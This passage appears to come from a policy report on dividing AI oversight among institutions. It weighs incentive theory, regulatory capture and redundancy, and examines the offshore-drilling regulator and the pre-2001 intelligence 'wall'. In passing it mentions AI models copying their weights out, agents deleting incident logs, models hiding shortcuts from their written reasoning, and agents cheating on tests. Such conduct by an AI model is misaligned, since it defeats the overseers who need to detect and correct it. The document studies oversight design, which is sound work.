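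2. A higher bonus leads the official to do more misuse work. If this makes control work more tiring, C₂ rises above zero, and the official cuts control work until C₂ is zero again. Each extra unit of misuse work displaces C₁₂/C₂₂ units of control work, where C₁₂ is the rise in C₂ from a unit of misuse work and C₂₂ the rise from a unit of control work.
3. The employer weighs the value of the added misuse work, B₁ per unit, against the value of the control work it displaces, B₂ per unit. The best bonus is

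α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Here r is the official's dislike of risk and σ² is the noise in the count. The denominator is always positive, so whether a bonus makes sense depends on the numerator.

For example, suppose the official's cost of effort is ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 6(t₁ + t₂), where t₁ is misuse work and t₂ is control work. Without a bonus, the official puts 4 units of effort into each task. A bonus of 3 per unit of misuse work raises misuse work to 8 units and cuts control work to 2. Total effort rises from 8 units to 10, but if a unit of control work is worth three times as much as a unit of misuse work, total value falls from 16 to 14. With this cost function, any bonus for misuse work lowers total value if control work is worth more than twice as much per unit.

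The effect is stronger when the official can swap time freely between the tasks. Any bonus for the measured task then reduces effort on the other to zero, and Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be best even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Governments rarely pay officials by the case, but promotions, budgets and praise from legislators can have the same effect if they depend on the number of accounts closed.

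The argument fails when work on one task makes the other easier. An inspector who reads agent logs for signs of a human intruder may become better at spotting a runaway agent, because both leave similar traces. In the model, C₁₂ is then negative, so rewarding one task increases effort on both.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also ask how an employer should divide many small tasks between two equally able workers. In their model, each task should be one worker's responsibility. One worker should take all the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong rewards, and the other should take those that are hard to measure, with weaker rewards and a lighter load.

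Applied to AI, this rule would group tasks by how easily their results can be measured, rather than create one institution for each risk. One institution would count chips and close fraudulent accounts, because both tasks produce frequent results. Another would try to prevent loss of control, the theft of model weights and the use of AI for mass killing, because these events are rare and success at preventing them is hard to measure. However, Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can divide tasks. For example, a factory can't make one worker responsible for speed and another for quality if both depend on the same movements.

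The best objection to using this result to argue for separate institutions is that the model has one employer and two workers, which fits two departments of one agency at least as well as two agencies. An agency could give its loss-of-control department its own staff and not judge them by case numbers.

The head of the agency might still move money from that department to the one with impressive figures. A legislature can prevent this by fixing each department's budget in law. A separate agency would have its own budget from the start. But it would have to defend that budget alone, perhaps after ten years in which nothing visible happened, and legislators are as likely as agency heads to prefer work they can count.

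### A mission that outsiders can judge

Officials also work to build their reputations, which affect their promotion and later jobs. *The economics of career concerns, part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) models this motive and finds that having multiple missions weakens it.

For example, suppose luck affects each of an official's results as much as talent does. Observers who see a single result will attribute half of any improvement to talent. If the official is responsible for two results, observers rely less on each and attribute only a third of an improvement in one to talent, so the same extra effort on one task adds a third less to the official's reputation.

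The problem is worse when the missions are "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders don't know which of them the agency is pursuing. If an AI agency reports a large fall in fraud, its leaders may be very capable, or they may have moved all their staff from loss of control to fraud. Observers who can't tell which is true will give the leaders less credit for the result.

Dewatripont and colleagues add that agencies with several missions receive less autonomy. A legislature might let an agency with one well-understood purpose stop a runaway AI agent on its own authority, but require a broader agency to ask a minister first.

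A separate institution is not guaranteed a clear mission, though. Official definitions of loss of control differ so much that the mission of an institution devoted to it would be vague until its founders chose a definition.

A broad agency can also get much of the benefit of specialization internally. Dewatripont and colleagues find that specialization strengthens officials' incentives and that professional standards create a sense of mission. Neither requires a separate institution. Japan's combined nuclear regulator, for example, still qualifies its safety and security inspectors separately. But departments can build their own reputations only if outsiders see each department's results and know who leads it, so an agency that publishes only overall figures would lose this advantage.

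### Protection against capture

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Bribery is the crudest form. An official may also go easy on a company because they hope to work there later, or because the agency depends on the company for information.

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, argue that a government can protect itself against collusion between regulators and firms by dividing tasks and sources of information among several regulators. In their model, separation helps even if the regulators are dishonest, because each one has less to offer a firm in return for a bribe.

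Suppose an AI company wants to hide one problem in its training records and another in its user records. It saves $100 million if both stay hidden. If either comes out, the authorities restrict the model, and hiding the other saves only $20 million. A single regulator who has found both problems could demand up to $100 million for silence. With a separate regulator for each problem, neither knows whether the other will report, so each can demand at most $20 million and be sure of getting it, or $40 million between them. The government can therefore encourage honest reports with much smaller rewards.

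The main condition for Laffont and Martimort's result is that the regulators make "safe" offers, which the company will accept whatever its circumstances. Regulators who gamble on larger demands, or who agree on a common price, do not meet this condition.

Separation can also reduce efficiency. *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) compares one regulator with two that act in sequence. With two, the company profits less from information the regulators lack, but the regulated activity is also less efficient. For AI, this could delay useful models or lead companies to make expensive changes that add little safety.

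The theory supports dividing oversight by type of evidence rather than by type of risk. One body could examine training records and another user records, even if both reported on misuse and misalignment. It might also help to separate the people who approve a model from those who investigate after something goes wrong, since an official who approved the model has a reason to blame something else. Three agencies for three risks would protect less well if they all hired from the same few companies and relied on those companies for access to models.

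Departments within one agency protect investigators' independence less well than they protect attention or a clear mission. They usually share a superior who can reassign an investigator or withhold a report. Giving a department's head a fixed term and the right to report directly to the legislature would help, but it would also make the department much like a separate agency.

### Secrets and membership

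Governments share intelligence most readily with small groups. If each person who can read a file has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is about 5% with 50 readers and 39% with 500. A small institution overseeing catastrophic misuse, with a fully security-cleared staff, might therefore receive reports on terrorist groups that intelligence services would withhold from a large AI agency.

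International bodies find it harder to protect sensitive information, because they need rival states as members and usually employ those states' citizens. Rivals could join at fairly low risk if the body only counted chips, but not if it also kept reports on how to steal model weights. Separation can also keep a scandal at one body from ending another's work, as when the IAEA's mandate in Iraq continued after UNSCOM was disbanded.

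A narrow agreement also gives governments fewer reasons to refuse. If one treaty required both chip counts and inspections of training records, a country that objected only to the inspections would probably stay out, and the members would learn nothing about its chips.

But the IAEA keeps its confidential advice on physical protection separate from its safeguards findings, and its members can choose whether to accept the Additional Protocol. An AI organization could likewise restrict files to particular departments and offer chip counts and training inspections as two agreements that members can accept independently.

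Voting rights are much harder to divide in this way, as the test-ban negotiations showed. The advantage of a separate institution is clearest when rival states would join only on new voting terms. This argument hardly applies to national agencies, which have no members to attract.

Secrecy also makes officials less accountable, according to the theory of reputation, because outsiders who can't see an institution's results can't reward good officials or notice bad ones. A small classified body might receive better information and still use it poorly for years.

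### How regulators with several missions perform

Much of the evidence on whether multiple missions harm performance comes from the United States. In *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan (2012) compared 144 federal agencies using the White House budget office's ratings from 2002 to 2008. The office rated nearly every government program, partly on how far it had achieved its goals. Carrigan combined the goal scores of 1,062 programs into one score from 0 to 100 for each agency, giving larger programs more weight.

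| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulatory programs | 11 | 63.3 |
| No regulatory programs | 95 | 56.2 |
| Both kinds of program | 38 | 47.9 |

Agencies with both kinds of program scored about 9 points lower than agencies in the other two groups. The gap was 9.5 points after Carrigan adjusted for funding and political leaning, and almost the same in a comparison of agencies within the same department of government. This gap is about a fifth of the average score of agencies with both kinds of program.

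In agencies that combine regulation with other work, regulatory programs averaged 49.0 and the others 48.2, so both did about equally badly. These scores do not support the common explanation that such agencies neglect regulation in favor of their other work.

Carrigan also tested whether confusion about goals explained the gap in performance. In a survey of federal employees, 29% of staff at combined agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32% at each of the other types of agency. Such confusion accounted for only part of the gap.

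One weakness of the ratings is that they came from George W. Bush's budget office, which gave higher scores to agencies with a conservative reputation. A difference in reputation about as large as that between the Department of Labor and the Department of the Interior was associated with an 11-point difference in score. Carrigan adjusted for this but could not observe the same agencies before and after their missions changed. Agencies with both kinds of program may simply have harder jobs.

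The more serious problem with applying the study to AI is that Carrigan counted an agency as combined only if it had both a regulatory program and a non-regulatory one, such as making grants or providing services. An agency that did nothing but regulate misuse, loss of control and proliferation would belong with the 11 pure regulators, which had the highest average. The study is therefore a reason not to add AI promotion or public services to an overseer's duties, but it isn't evidence that one agency can't regulate several risks.

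*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) finds that US agencies with more programs perform worse, largely because they are more likely to have to take conflicting stances toward the people or companies they deal with.

AI oversight could create such a conflict. An overseer trying to prevent misuse often needs developers' cooperation, since they notice suspicious customers first and can report them. The same overseer has to treat developers as suspects when it guards against loss of control, and demand records they would prefer to keep private. A company that expects a fine over its training methods might become less willing to volunteer information about its users. Two agencies could take different attitudes toward developers, although a company might distrust both if it knew they shared files.

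Tasks with conflicting goals may still need close coordination, and in some cases one agency handles them better than two would, so Carrigan does not conclude that governments should always separate missions. Carrigan also finds that keeping groups apart within one agency reduces confusion about goals but makes the benefits of working closely together harder to obtain. Departments are therefore an imperfect substitute for separate agencies, and a merged agency that strictly separates its departments may lose some of the merger's intended benefits.

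### The Minerals Management Service

The US Minerals Management Service is the best-known recent example of a regulator broken up because of its conflicting missions. It leased areas of the seabed to oil companies, regulated the drilling and collected the government's share of the revenue. The Department of the Interior created it in 1982, and before the breakup it had about 1,600 employees, according to Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time*.

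The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing eleven people and causing the largest marine oil spill in US history. A federal investigation found that making the same office responsible for both leasing and safety had caused "a confusion of goals" and left the office more open to outside pressure, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), from Jared Huffman's office.

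The department announced the breakup within a month of the explosion. Revenue collection went to a separate office in 2010. In October 2011 the rest became two bureaus, one for leasing and planning and the other for safety and environmental enforcement.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, tracked the reorganization for years. *Oil and Gas Management* (2012) found that the department had mostly kept to its timetable but was having trouble hiring, training and keeping staff. *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) found that the safety bureau still relied on investigation procedures from before the disaster and had no clear criteria for choosing between warnings, fines and other penalties. A consultant had assessed the bureau's oversight and designed new enforcement tools, but the bureau had not started using them.

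In 2017 GAO blamed weak commitment among the bureau's leaders and doubted that its internal reforms would succeed without pressure from higher up in the department. Conditions then improved, and in 2021, almost ten years after the split, GAO removed the restructuring of offshore oversight from its list of high-risk government programs, according to *Offshore Oil and Gas Oversight Removed from GAO High Risk List* (2021), a report by the industry group Energy Workforce.

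Some failures continued in both bureaus after the split. Companies have to remove wells and platforms when production ends. GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* found that the safety bureau did not effectively enforce the deadlines, while the leasing bureau did not make sure companies could pay for the work. Both bureaus had clearer missions but still lacked the means or the will to carry them out. A new AI agency would also have to recruit experts and write procedures before specialization could bring much benefit, and AI would be changing in the meantime.

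The safety bureau's history is also a test of whether internal departments can replace separate agencies. Because investigators had worried that the old Service put oil production ahead of the environment, in 2011 the new bureau set up an environmental division whose field staff reported to headquarters rather than to regional managers. The bureau reversed this less than four years later, in February 2015, and GAO found no analysis of the risks in the bureau's planning documents.

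The two bureaus stayed separate for longer, but on 10 July 2026 the Secretary of the Interior merged them again, as the Marine Minerals Administration. The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* gives the reasons: each bureau had its own executives, computer systems and support staff, and coordination between them took time. The department also argued that company failures, more than its own organization, had caused the 2010 disaster. This is compatible with the earlier finding about confused goals, since a weak regulator may fail to stop a careless company.

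Revenue collection remains separate, explicitly to avoid conflicts of interest. The Secretary had divided leasing from safety by order, so another order could end the division. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission by statute in 1974, and that separation still stands. The legal basis of a separation may matter more for its survival than whether the parts are called departments, bureaus or agencies.

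Opponents have asked GAO to examine the merger, and one former investigator called it "exceedingly reckless". Walter Cruickshank, a former offshore regulator, said a well-designed merged agency could still focus on safety. *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton* (Patteson, 2026) reported that the new agency's acting director announced a move to the oil services company in August 2026. Such moves are reason to worry about capture, but this one doesn't show that the director favored the industry, or that two bureaus would have prevented it.

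The merger's results will be hard to interpret because the department is changing much more than the agency's structure. The combined workforce has fallen from about 1,500 under the Biden administration to about 1,000, according to E&E News' *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*, and the agency is also taking on offshore mining. If safety gets worse, the loss of a third of the staff will be as plausible a cause as the merger.

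## What dividing oversight costs

When the US government merged its two offshore drilling bureaus again in July 2026, one of its stated reasons was that coordination between them took time. Separate AI institutions would lose time in the same way, and they could also fail more seriously. No institution would be responsible for some cases. Developers would answer the same questions several times and might receive contradictory orders. Evidence might not reach the people who need it, a few experts would have to cover several institutions, and companies or states could choose the least demanding overseer.

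### How division fails

A case can go unhandled when every agency that hears of it has a reason to leave it to another. If a model's weights turn up on an outside server, the agency responsible for proliferation may wait for proof that someone stole them, while the agency responsible for loss of control waits for proof that the model escaped. Meanwhile, nobody orders the company to preserve its logs.

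This can happen even when several people have read the evidence. In March 2000 the CIA's unit on Osama bin Laden received a cable reporting that a man the unit had tracked in Asia had flown to Los Angeles. According to the 9/11 Commission's *911 Report*, several members of the unit opened the cable and none acted. The officer who had tracked him was no longer responsible for the case, and the unit's desk officers, unlike FBI agents, did not keep cases from beginning to end.

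Duplicated demands fall mainly on developers. Each overseer needs to know which models a company runs, what they can do and who has access to them. Each may also want the answers in its own format and by its own deadline. The engineers who would otherwise be monitoring the models are often the people best able to answer. Government bodies can burden one another in the same way. The 9/11 Commission warned that duplication in US intelligence put extra demands on hard-pressed collectors such as the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications.

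The number of possible links between overseers also grows quickly as agencies are added. If ten countries each had three AI agencies, 435 pairs of agencies might need an agreement on sharing information, compared with 45 pairs if each country had one agency.

Environmental law offers an example of conflicting orders. Cihon, Maas and Kemp note in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) that the 1987 Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons in place of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases, so the protocol promoted what the climate treaties were meant to reduce. Governments took nearly three decades to agree on an amendment that resolved the conflict.

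Separate agencies could also give developers incompatible orders about a model's written reasoning. An agency worried about misuse might order them to train models never to write out the steps for making a weapon, even in their reasoning. Another agency, worried about loss of control, might forbid all training pressure on the reasoning, because Google's small training run showed that such pressure can make a model stop mentioning its shortcuts.

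Competition for experts matters most when they are scarce. Suppose a country can recruit 12 people who know how to investigate a training run, and each investigation needs five. One agency with all 12 could run two investigations at once, but if three agencies had four each, none could run an investigation on its own. They could lend each other staff, but first they would have to agree whose case was more urgent. They might also bid up salaries without increasing the number of experts.

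Companies could also exploit the division. When a model turns up outside its developer's network, the developer may be the victim of a theft, or the model may have copied itself out, which would cast suspicion on the developer's training and monitoring. If separate agencies handle theft and escape, the developer has a reason to report a theft until the evidence rules it out. A single overseer would receive the report either way, though the developer might still call the event a theft.

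### The wall before September 2001

The best-documented case of withheld evidence is the "wall" between intelligence and criminal investigations in the United States. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information*, by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, explains that the wall began with a reasonable worry that a defense lawyer might get evidence thrown out if prosecutors took too large a part in an intelligence investigation. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 lets a special court approve wiretaps and searches aimed at foreign powers and their agents. Other courts let prosecutors use the results only if the "primary purpose" had been to gather intelligence.

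In 1995 the Attorney General issued rules on contacts between the FBI and Justice Department prosecutors. The rules kept prosecutors from directing intelligence investigations but required the FBI to notify them of facts that pointed to a significant federal crime. The legal office that prepared the surveillance applications then blocked contacts the rules required. A senior FBI official warned agents that contacting prosecutors without this office's permission was a "career stopper". Within about two years the FBI had also begun separating its intelligence agents from its criminal investigators.

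The barriers rose again in 2000, after the surveillance court learned of errors in about 100 applications. The court wanted a signed certificate from everyone at the FBI who read the material. The NSA put a warning against sharing with criminal investigators on all its counterterrorism reports, because checking which ones drew on such surveillance would have delayed them. FBI staff came to fear losing their jobs if they shared too much, but nobody seems to have feared punishment for withholding information.

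On 11 June 2001, two FBI analysts and a CIA analyst met FBI agents in New York who were investigating the previous year's bombing of the USS Cole, an American warship, in Yemen. One of the FBI analysts showed the agents surveillance photographs from a meeting in Kuala Lumpur, including some of Khalid al Mihdhar. Three months later, Mihdhar and his travel companion, Nawaf al Hazmi, were among the September 11 hijackers. The 9/11 Commission established what the agents could have learned and why they did not.

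| Information | Who had it | Why the agents did not get it |
|---|---|---|
| Mihdhar's link to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East | An FBI analyst, from NSA reports | The reports carried a warning against sharing with criminal investigators |
| Mihdhar's US visa and Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles | The CIA analyst | Nobody asked, and the analyst felt unauthorized to answer FBI questions about CIA information |
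| A source's identification of a planner of the Cole bombing at the Kuala Lumpur meeting | The CIA, whose analyst at the meeting knew of it | It appeared only in internal CIA reports that the FBI's investigators could not read |

The FBI analyst assumed the CIA analyst would volunteer anything important. Mihdhar received a new visa two days later and flew to New York on 4 July.

In late August, analysts realized that Mihdhar was in the country and asked the FBI's New York office to find him. An experienced agent on the Cole case wanted to join the search, but the FBI analyst wrongly replied that the wall excluded criminal agents. The agent could have searched under the existing Cole investigation, and the NSA had already approved the use of its information. The search went to one agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, and the request was labeled in a way that allowed 30 days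 to complete it. The Commission concluded that a larger effort might have found both men, though it would have taken luck as well as skill.

The story shows how evidence gets lost, but one failure cannot show how often this happens. It also supports merging institutions less than it seems to. The CIA and the FBI were separate agencies, but the wall divided people within the Justice Department and then within the FBI. People in the same organization withheld evidence from each other because of rules and fear. The government effectively removed the wall in 2002 by changing the law and the procedures, without merging any institutions.

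AI oversight could easily develop its own barriers to sharing information. A misuse agency would hold intelligence it had promised not to pass on, and a loss-of-control agency would hold trade secrets on similar terms. Prosecutors might also have trouble using company logs inspectors had obtained without a criminal warrant. Lawyers would then have good reasons to restrict contact between agencies, and cautious staff might restrict it more than the lawyers intended.

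### Six considerations for international institutions

Cihon and colleagues ask whether one global organization should govern AI or whether a patchwork of bodies can do it. They cover international AI governance in general, from autonomous weapons to job automation, so their evidence bears only indirectly on separate institutions for three severe risks. They discuss six considerations and conclude that two favor centralization, two favor division and two depend on how the institutions are designed.

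A centralized institution can have more political power than several separate ones. The World Trade Organization (WTO) became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules. No environmental body has comparable authority, and overlapping environmental treaties have led to disputes over jurisdiction and contradictory policies. However, the WTO's influence may have led the environmental negotiators to give up measures they needed.

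Dividing oversight is also inefficient and makes it harder to take part. Poor countries struggle to attend the meetings and file the reports that hundreds of separate environmental agreements require. In AI governance, the burden also falls on campaign groups and charities. Companies can afford to send people to every meeting, so regulators in a divided system may hear more from the industry than from its critics.

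Slowness and brittleness count in favor of dividing oversight. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% tariff cut, while 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut in the negotiating round that began in 1986. At the pace AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete would double 19 times in 91 months. Smaller groups of like-minded states can often move faster, especially when they work informally.

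A central institution may be hard to change once it exists. The International Labour Organization, for example, struggled in the 1990s to reform how it makes rules. A single institution also gives lobbyists a single target. Critics accused the World Health Organization of yielding to corporate influence during the 2009 flu pandemic. If the only global AI body failed publicly, governments might lose confidence in later, better proposals. A patchwork of institutions would fail as completely only if all of them failed at once.

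Cihon and colleagues qualify this argument. Rich and powerful actors may find it easier to capture many small bodies, because weaker parties cannot be present in all of them. Governments can also make a central body less brittle through periodic renegotiation or clauses that end its powers on a fixed date unless members renew them.

Division also eases the trade-off between *breadth* (many members) and *depth* (strict rules). Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change kept its legal obligations light so that the US president could join without the Senate's approval. This weakened the agreement for every other country too, and the United States later withdrew regardless. With separate treaties, a powerful state can refuse one without weakening the others.

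Forum shopping, or taking an issue to whichever body suits one's interests, can help or harm. Developed countries moved intellectual property in trade from a UN development body to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But when talks on landmines stalled in one UN forum, campaigners and sympathetic governments moved them elsewhere and obtained a treaty banning the weapons. The United States has led most successful moves, which suggests that a choice of AI forums would mostly benefit states that already lead in AI.

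Policy is usually easier to coordinate within one institution, but separate bodies sometimes manage it. The WTO grew out of an earlier tariff agreement and many smaller trade treaties, although this took decades. Supporters of "polycentric" governance, in which many bodies make decisions, argue that these bodies try different policies and learn from each other. Dividing oversight is riskier for AI in one respect, because rules on computing power or data affect almost every use of the technology. Two bodies that regulated the same chips for different purposes would constantly interfere with each other.

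Cihon and colleagues recommend watching whether existing bodies conflict, cooperate and fill gaps before deciding to centralize, because they fear that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation. Their advice is sensible for a global organization, but two of their arguments apply poorly to the question of whether each risk needs its own institution. Any new treaty is slow, so three treaties would help only if at least one of them could start much sooner than a combined one. And the trade-off between wide membership and strict rules doesn't arise within a country, because companies can't decline to join.

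### How many boundary cases it takes

Whether the gains from specialization outweigh these losses depends heavily on how many cases cross the lines between institutions. A simple model uses four quantities:

- *p* is the share of cases that specialist institutions catch when no handover is involved.
- *q* is the share of all cases that a joint body catches.
- *s* is the share of cases that are boundary cases.
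- *h* is the share of catchable boundary cases that the specialists lose in the handover.

The specialists catch p(1 − s) in clear cases and ps(1 − h) in boundary cases, which together come to p(1 − sh). Division therefore wins when

p(1 − sh) > q

Suppose specialist institutions catch 80% of the cases that reach them, a joint institution catches 70% of all cases, and handovers between specialists lose 40% of boundary cases. Separate institutions then catch more cases than a joint one only if boundary cases make up less than about 31% of the total.

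| Boundary cases | Specialists catch | Joint body catches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 70% |
| 20% | 73.6% | 70% |
| 50% | 64% | 70% |

These numbers are invented, and modest changes to them can reverse the result. If better procedures halved the handover loss to 20%, divided oversight would do better as long as boundary cases made up less than 62.5% of the total. A joint body may also lose cases between its own departments, as Japan's nuclear regulator did when its commissioners did not hear of a security breach for months. If a joint body loses 10% of boundary cases, the original threshold rises from 31% to 40%.

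The severity of the cases matters too. If only 20% are boundary cases but each does three times as much harm as an ordinary one, they account for 43% of all harm. Specialists would then catch more cases than the joint body but less of the harm, 66% against 70%. A stolen model that its thieves cannot control may well be worse than an ordinary fraud, so an overseer that counted cases without weighting them by harm could choose the wrong structure.

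The share of boundary cases would also be hard to measure, because an institution that assigns each report to one category on arrival will record very few of them. The share depends on how the founders divide oversight. An event that involves two risks is a boundary case if they divide it by risk, but may not be if they divide it by type of evidence.

### Overlap as insurance

The model assumes that each case goes to one overseer at a time. Landau (1969), in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, argued that governments are often too eager to remove duplication. He began with an emergency landing, when his airliner had a problem with its rudder but the pilot landed safely using other features of the aircraft. Engineers include such spare capacity on purpose, but reformers of public administration tend to treat it as waste.

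Landau drew on the mathematician John von Neumann, who had shown how to build a reliable system from unreliable parts. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), Landau explains that the chance of failure falls exponentially as redundancy increases. Two AI overseers that each independently catch half of all cases would together catch 75%, and a third would raise that to 87.5%.

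Overlap also helps overseers estimate how much they are missing. Landau argued in another passage, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), that an organization with the fewest possible parts could not detect its own errors. Suppose two independent overseers each find 50 incidents, and 25 appear on both lists. Each found half of the incidents on the other's list, which suggests that each finds about half of all incidents. The total is therefore probably about 100, of which about 25 are on neither list. A single overseer could not make this estimate from its own list of 50.

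The argument depends on independence. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) shows that engineers have often assumed it wrongly. In 1996 the guidance computer of the first Ariane 5 rocket and its identical backup shut down within milliseconds of each other because their software had produced a number too large for them to handle, and the rocket broke up. In 1982 a Boeing 747 flew through volcanic ash and lost all four engines, which engineers had thought practically impossible.

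The weakness AI overseers share would most likely be their reliance on the company's data. If an agent deletes the log of an incident, every agency that relies on that log will miss the incident. Suppose this happens in a fifth of cases, and each of two overseers independently catches half of the rest. Together they catch 60% of incidents, compared with the 75% they would catch if no logs were deleted. Adding more overseers who use the same data could never raise the total above 80%. Comparing the overseers' lists of incidents would not reveal the problem, because the incidents with deleted logs would not be on any of them.

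Giving an overseer a different source of evidence can help as much as adding another institution. If one of the two overseers had its own records, such as those from data-center operators or victims, and caught half of all cases, the pair would catch 70%. Adding a third overseer that used the company's data instead would also bring the total to 70%, probably at greater expense.

### When more overseers make things worse

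After the September 2001 attacks, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure. His argument has three parts and applies to any system in which people back each other up.

An added component can itself cause the whole system to fail, which engineers call a common-mode error. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* discusses Sagan's example of a spare engine that catches fire and brings down the aircraft. A new guard can also turn out to be working for the terrorists. Each additional AI overseer with access to model weights or training records is another place to steal them from. If each institution independently has a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak among three institutions is nearly 6%.

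People may also work less carefully when they know that others are checking, which Sagan calls social shirking. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) mentions the Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people had reviewed. It crashed in 2004, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem, though the crash does not prove it. An AI agency might similarly examine a model only briefly because a better-known agency had already tested it.

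Overcompensation means taking greater risks because a system seems safer. A developer might give an agent wider access after two agencies approve it, even if both relied on the developer's own test results.

Ghaffarzadegan simulated a security force to see whether these effects could make hiring more guards backfire. Common-mode error alone could cause a backfire. Shirking wasted effort and made common-mode error worse. Overcompensation did not cause a backfire, but it made the system more vulnerable to common-mode error. Ghaffarzadegan built the simulation on Sagan's hypotheses, so it tests whether his reasoning is consistent and cannot show how strong the effects are in real organizations.

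Replying to Sagan in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) pointed out that no public data existed on the strength of these effects. Sagan had illustrated shirking with a guard who is 75% effective alone, and assumed that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn thought it more plausible to multiply everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each added guard. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds, if the guards otherwise act independently.

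| Guards | Sagan's assumption | Bunn's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

The two assumptions lead to opposite advice about a force of six, but they hardly differ for a force of two. If shirking is the only concern, a second AI overseer is therefore worth adding under either assumption, while a third is worth adding under only one. Bunn adds that larger groups can guard against traitors by requiring two people to be present for critical tasks. A similar rule could require two AI institutions to agree before anyone moves a copy of a model's weights.

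The value of a second overseer also depends on the overseers' own aims. Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) models a political leader who can give the same task to several agencies, each with its own preferences. Redundancy can help if the agencies want something different from the leader, but it helps less if even one agency has similar aims. Several agencies may also achieve less than one if each leaves the effort to the others. A second AI overseer is thus most useful when the legislature has reason to think the first has become too close to the industry.

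Much duplication in government is unplanned. More than a dozen US federal agencies share responsibility for food safety, and 82 federal programs aim to ensure teacher quality. Doran, in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, traces this to congressional committees with overlapping jurisdictions, which create programs partly to protect their own territory. AI agencies created this way would probably request the same company data, adding expense without the independence that makes overlap valuable.

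Even well-designed overlap increases false alarms. If two independent overseers each wrongly flag 5% of harmless cases, together they flag almost 10%. They will also disagree, and someone has to decide which to believe before halting a training run or letting it continue. Downer describes the same difficulty in aircraft, where the mechanism that chooses between a component and its backup usually has no backup of its own. In 1989, the pilot of a British airliner with one damaged engine shut down the working one, and the plane crashed near Kegworth.

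## Who oversees which AI risk today

By December 2026 no government had built a separate institution for each of the three AI risks or given all three to one body. Trade officials control chip exports, as they controlled exports of other sensitive goods long before AI. AI testers, police and intelligence services share the work on misuse. The body that already tests models usually handles loss of control too, but most of these bodies cannot give companies orders.

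### Britain's AI Security Institute

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, which probably makes it the best-funded government tester of AI models. Companies voluntarily let it test their models, often before release. It has no statutory powers, so it cannot delay a release or fine anyone.

The British government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A new team on criminal misuse would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. "Security" usually means protection against human adversaries, so the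 change looked like a shift from misalignment toward misuse.

AISI's work on loss of control grew after its change of name, at least in absolute terms. In April 2025 it released RepliBench, which tests whether a model can obtain computing power, copy its weights and keep itself running. Its May 2025 research agenda lists teams for autonomous systems, alignment, and control (ways to keep a possibly misaligned model from doing harm), alongside teams for hacking, dangerous science and crime. In July 2025 it opened the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers that began with £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026. AISI does not break down its published budget by risk, so it is hard to tell whether the share spent on loss of control grew too.

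Some of the new money came from OpenAI, whose models AISI tests. The conflict of interest is modest because the grants go to outside researchers, not AISI's testers. A regulator with power to punish OpenAI could hardly accept the same arrangement.

Other British bodies hold the legal powers. Police and the National Crime Agency investigate people who misuse AI, and a unit in the trade department licenses exports. The National Cyber Security Centre advises companies on protecting model weights, but nobody inspects that protection the way the Office for Nuclear Regulation inspects nuclear sites.

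### The United States

Several US agencies oversee parts of misuse and proliferation, and none has a clear duty to oversee loss of control.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It too had "safety" in its name until June 2025, when the department renamed it and told it to evaluate capabilities that could threaten national security, such as hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons. The center also assesses foreign models and is the industry's main government contact for testing. It relies on voluntary agreements with companies. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, about a ninth of AISI's annual budget.

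CAISI's staff do some work relevant to misalignment, such as work on agents that cheat in tests. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for research into understanding and controlling AI systems. But such research does not make any official responsible for finding out whether a company's internal agents are obeying the company.

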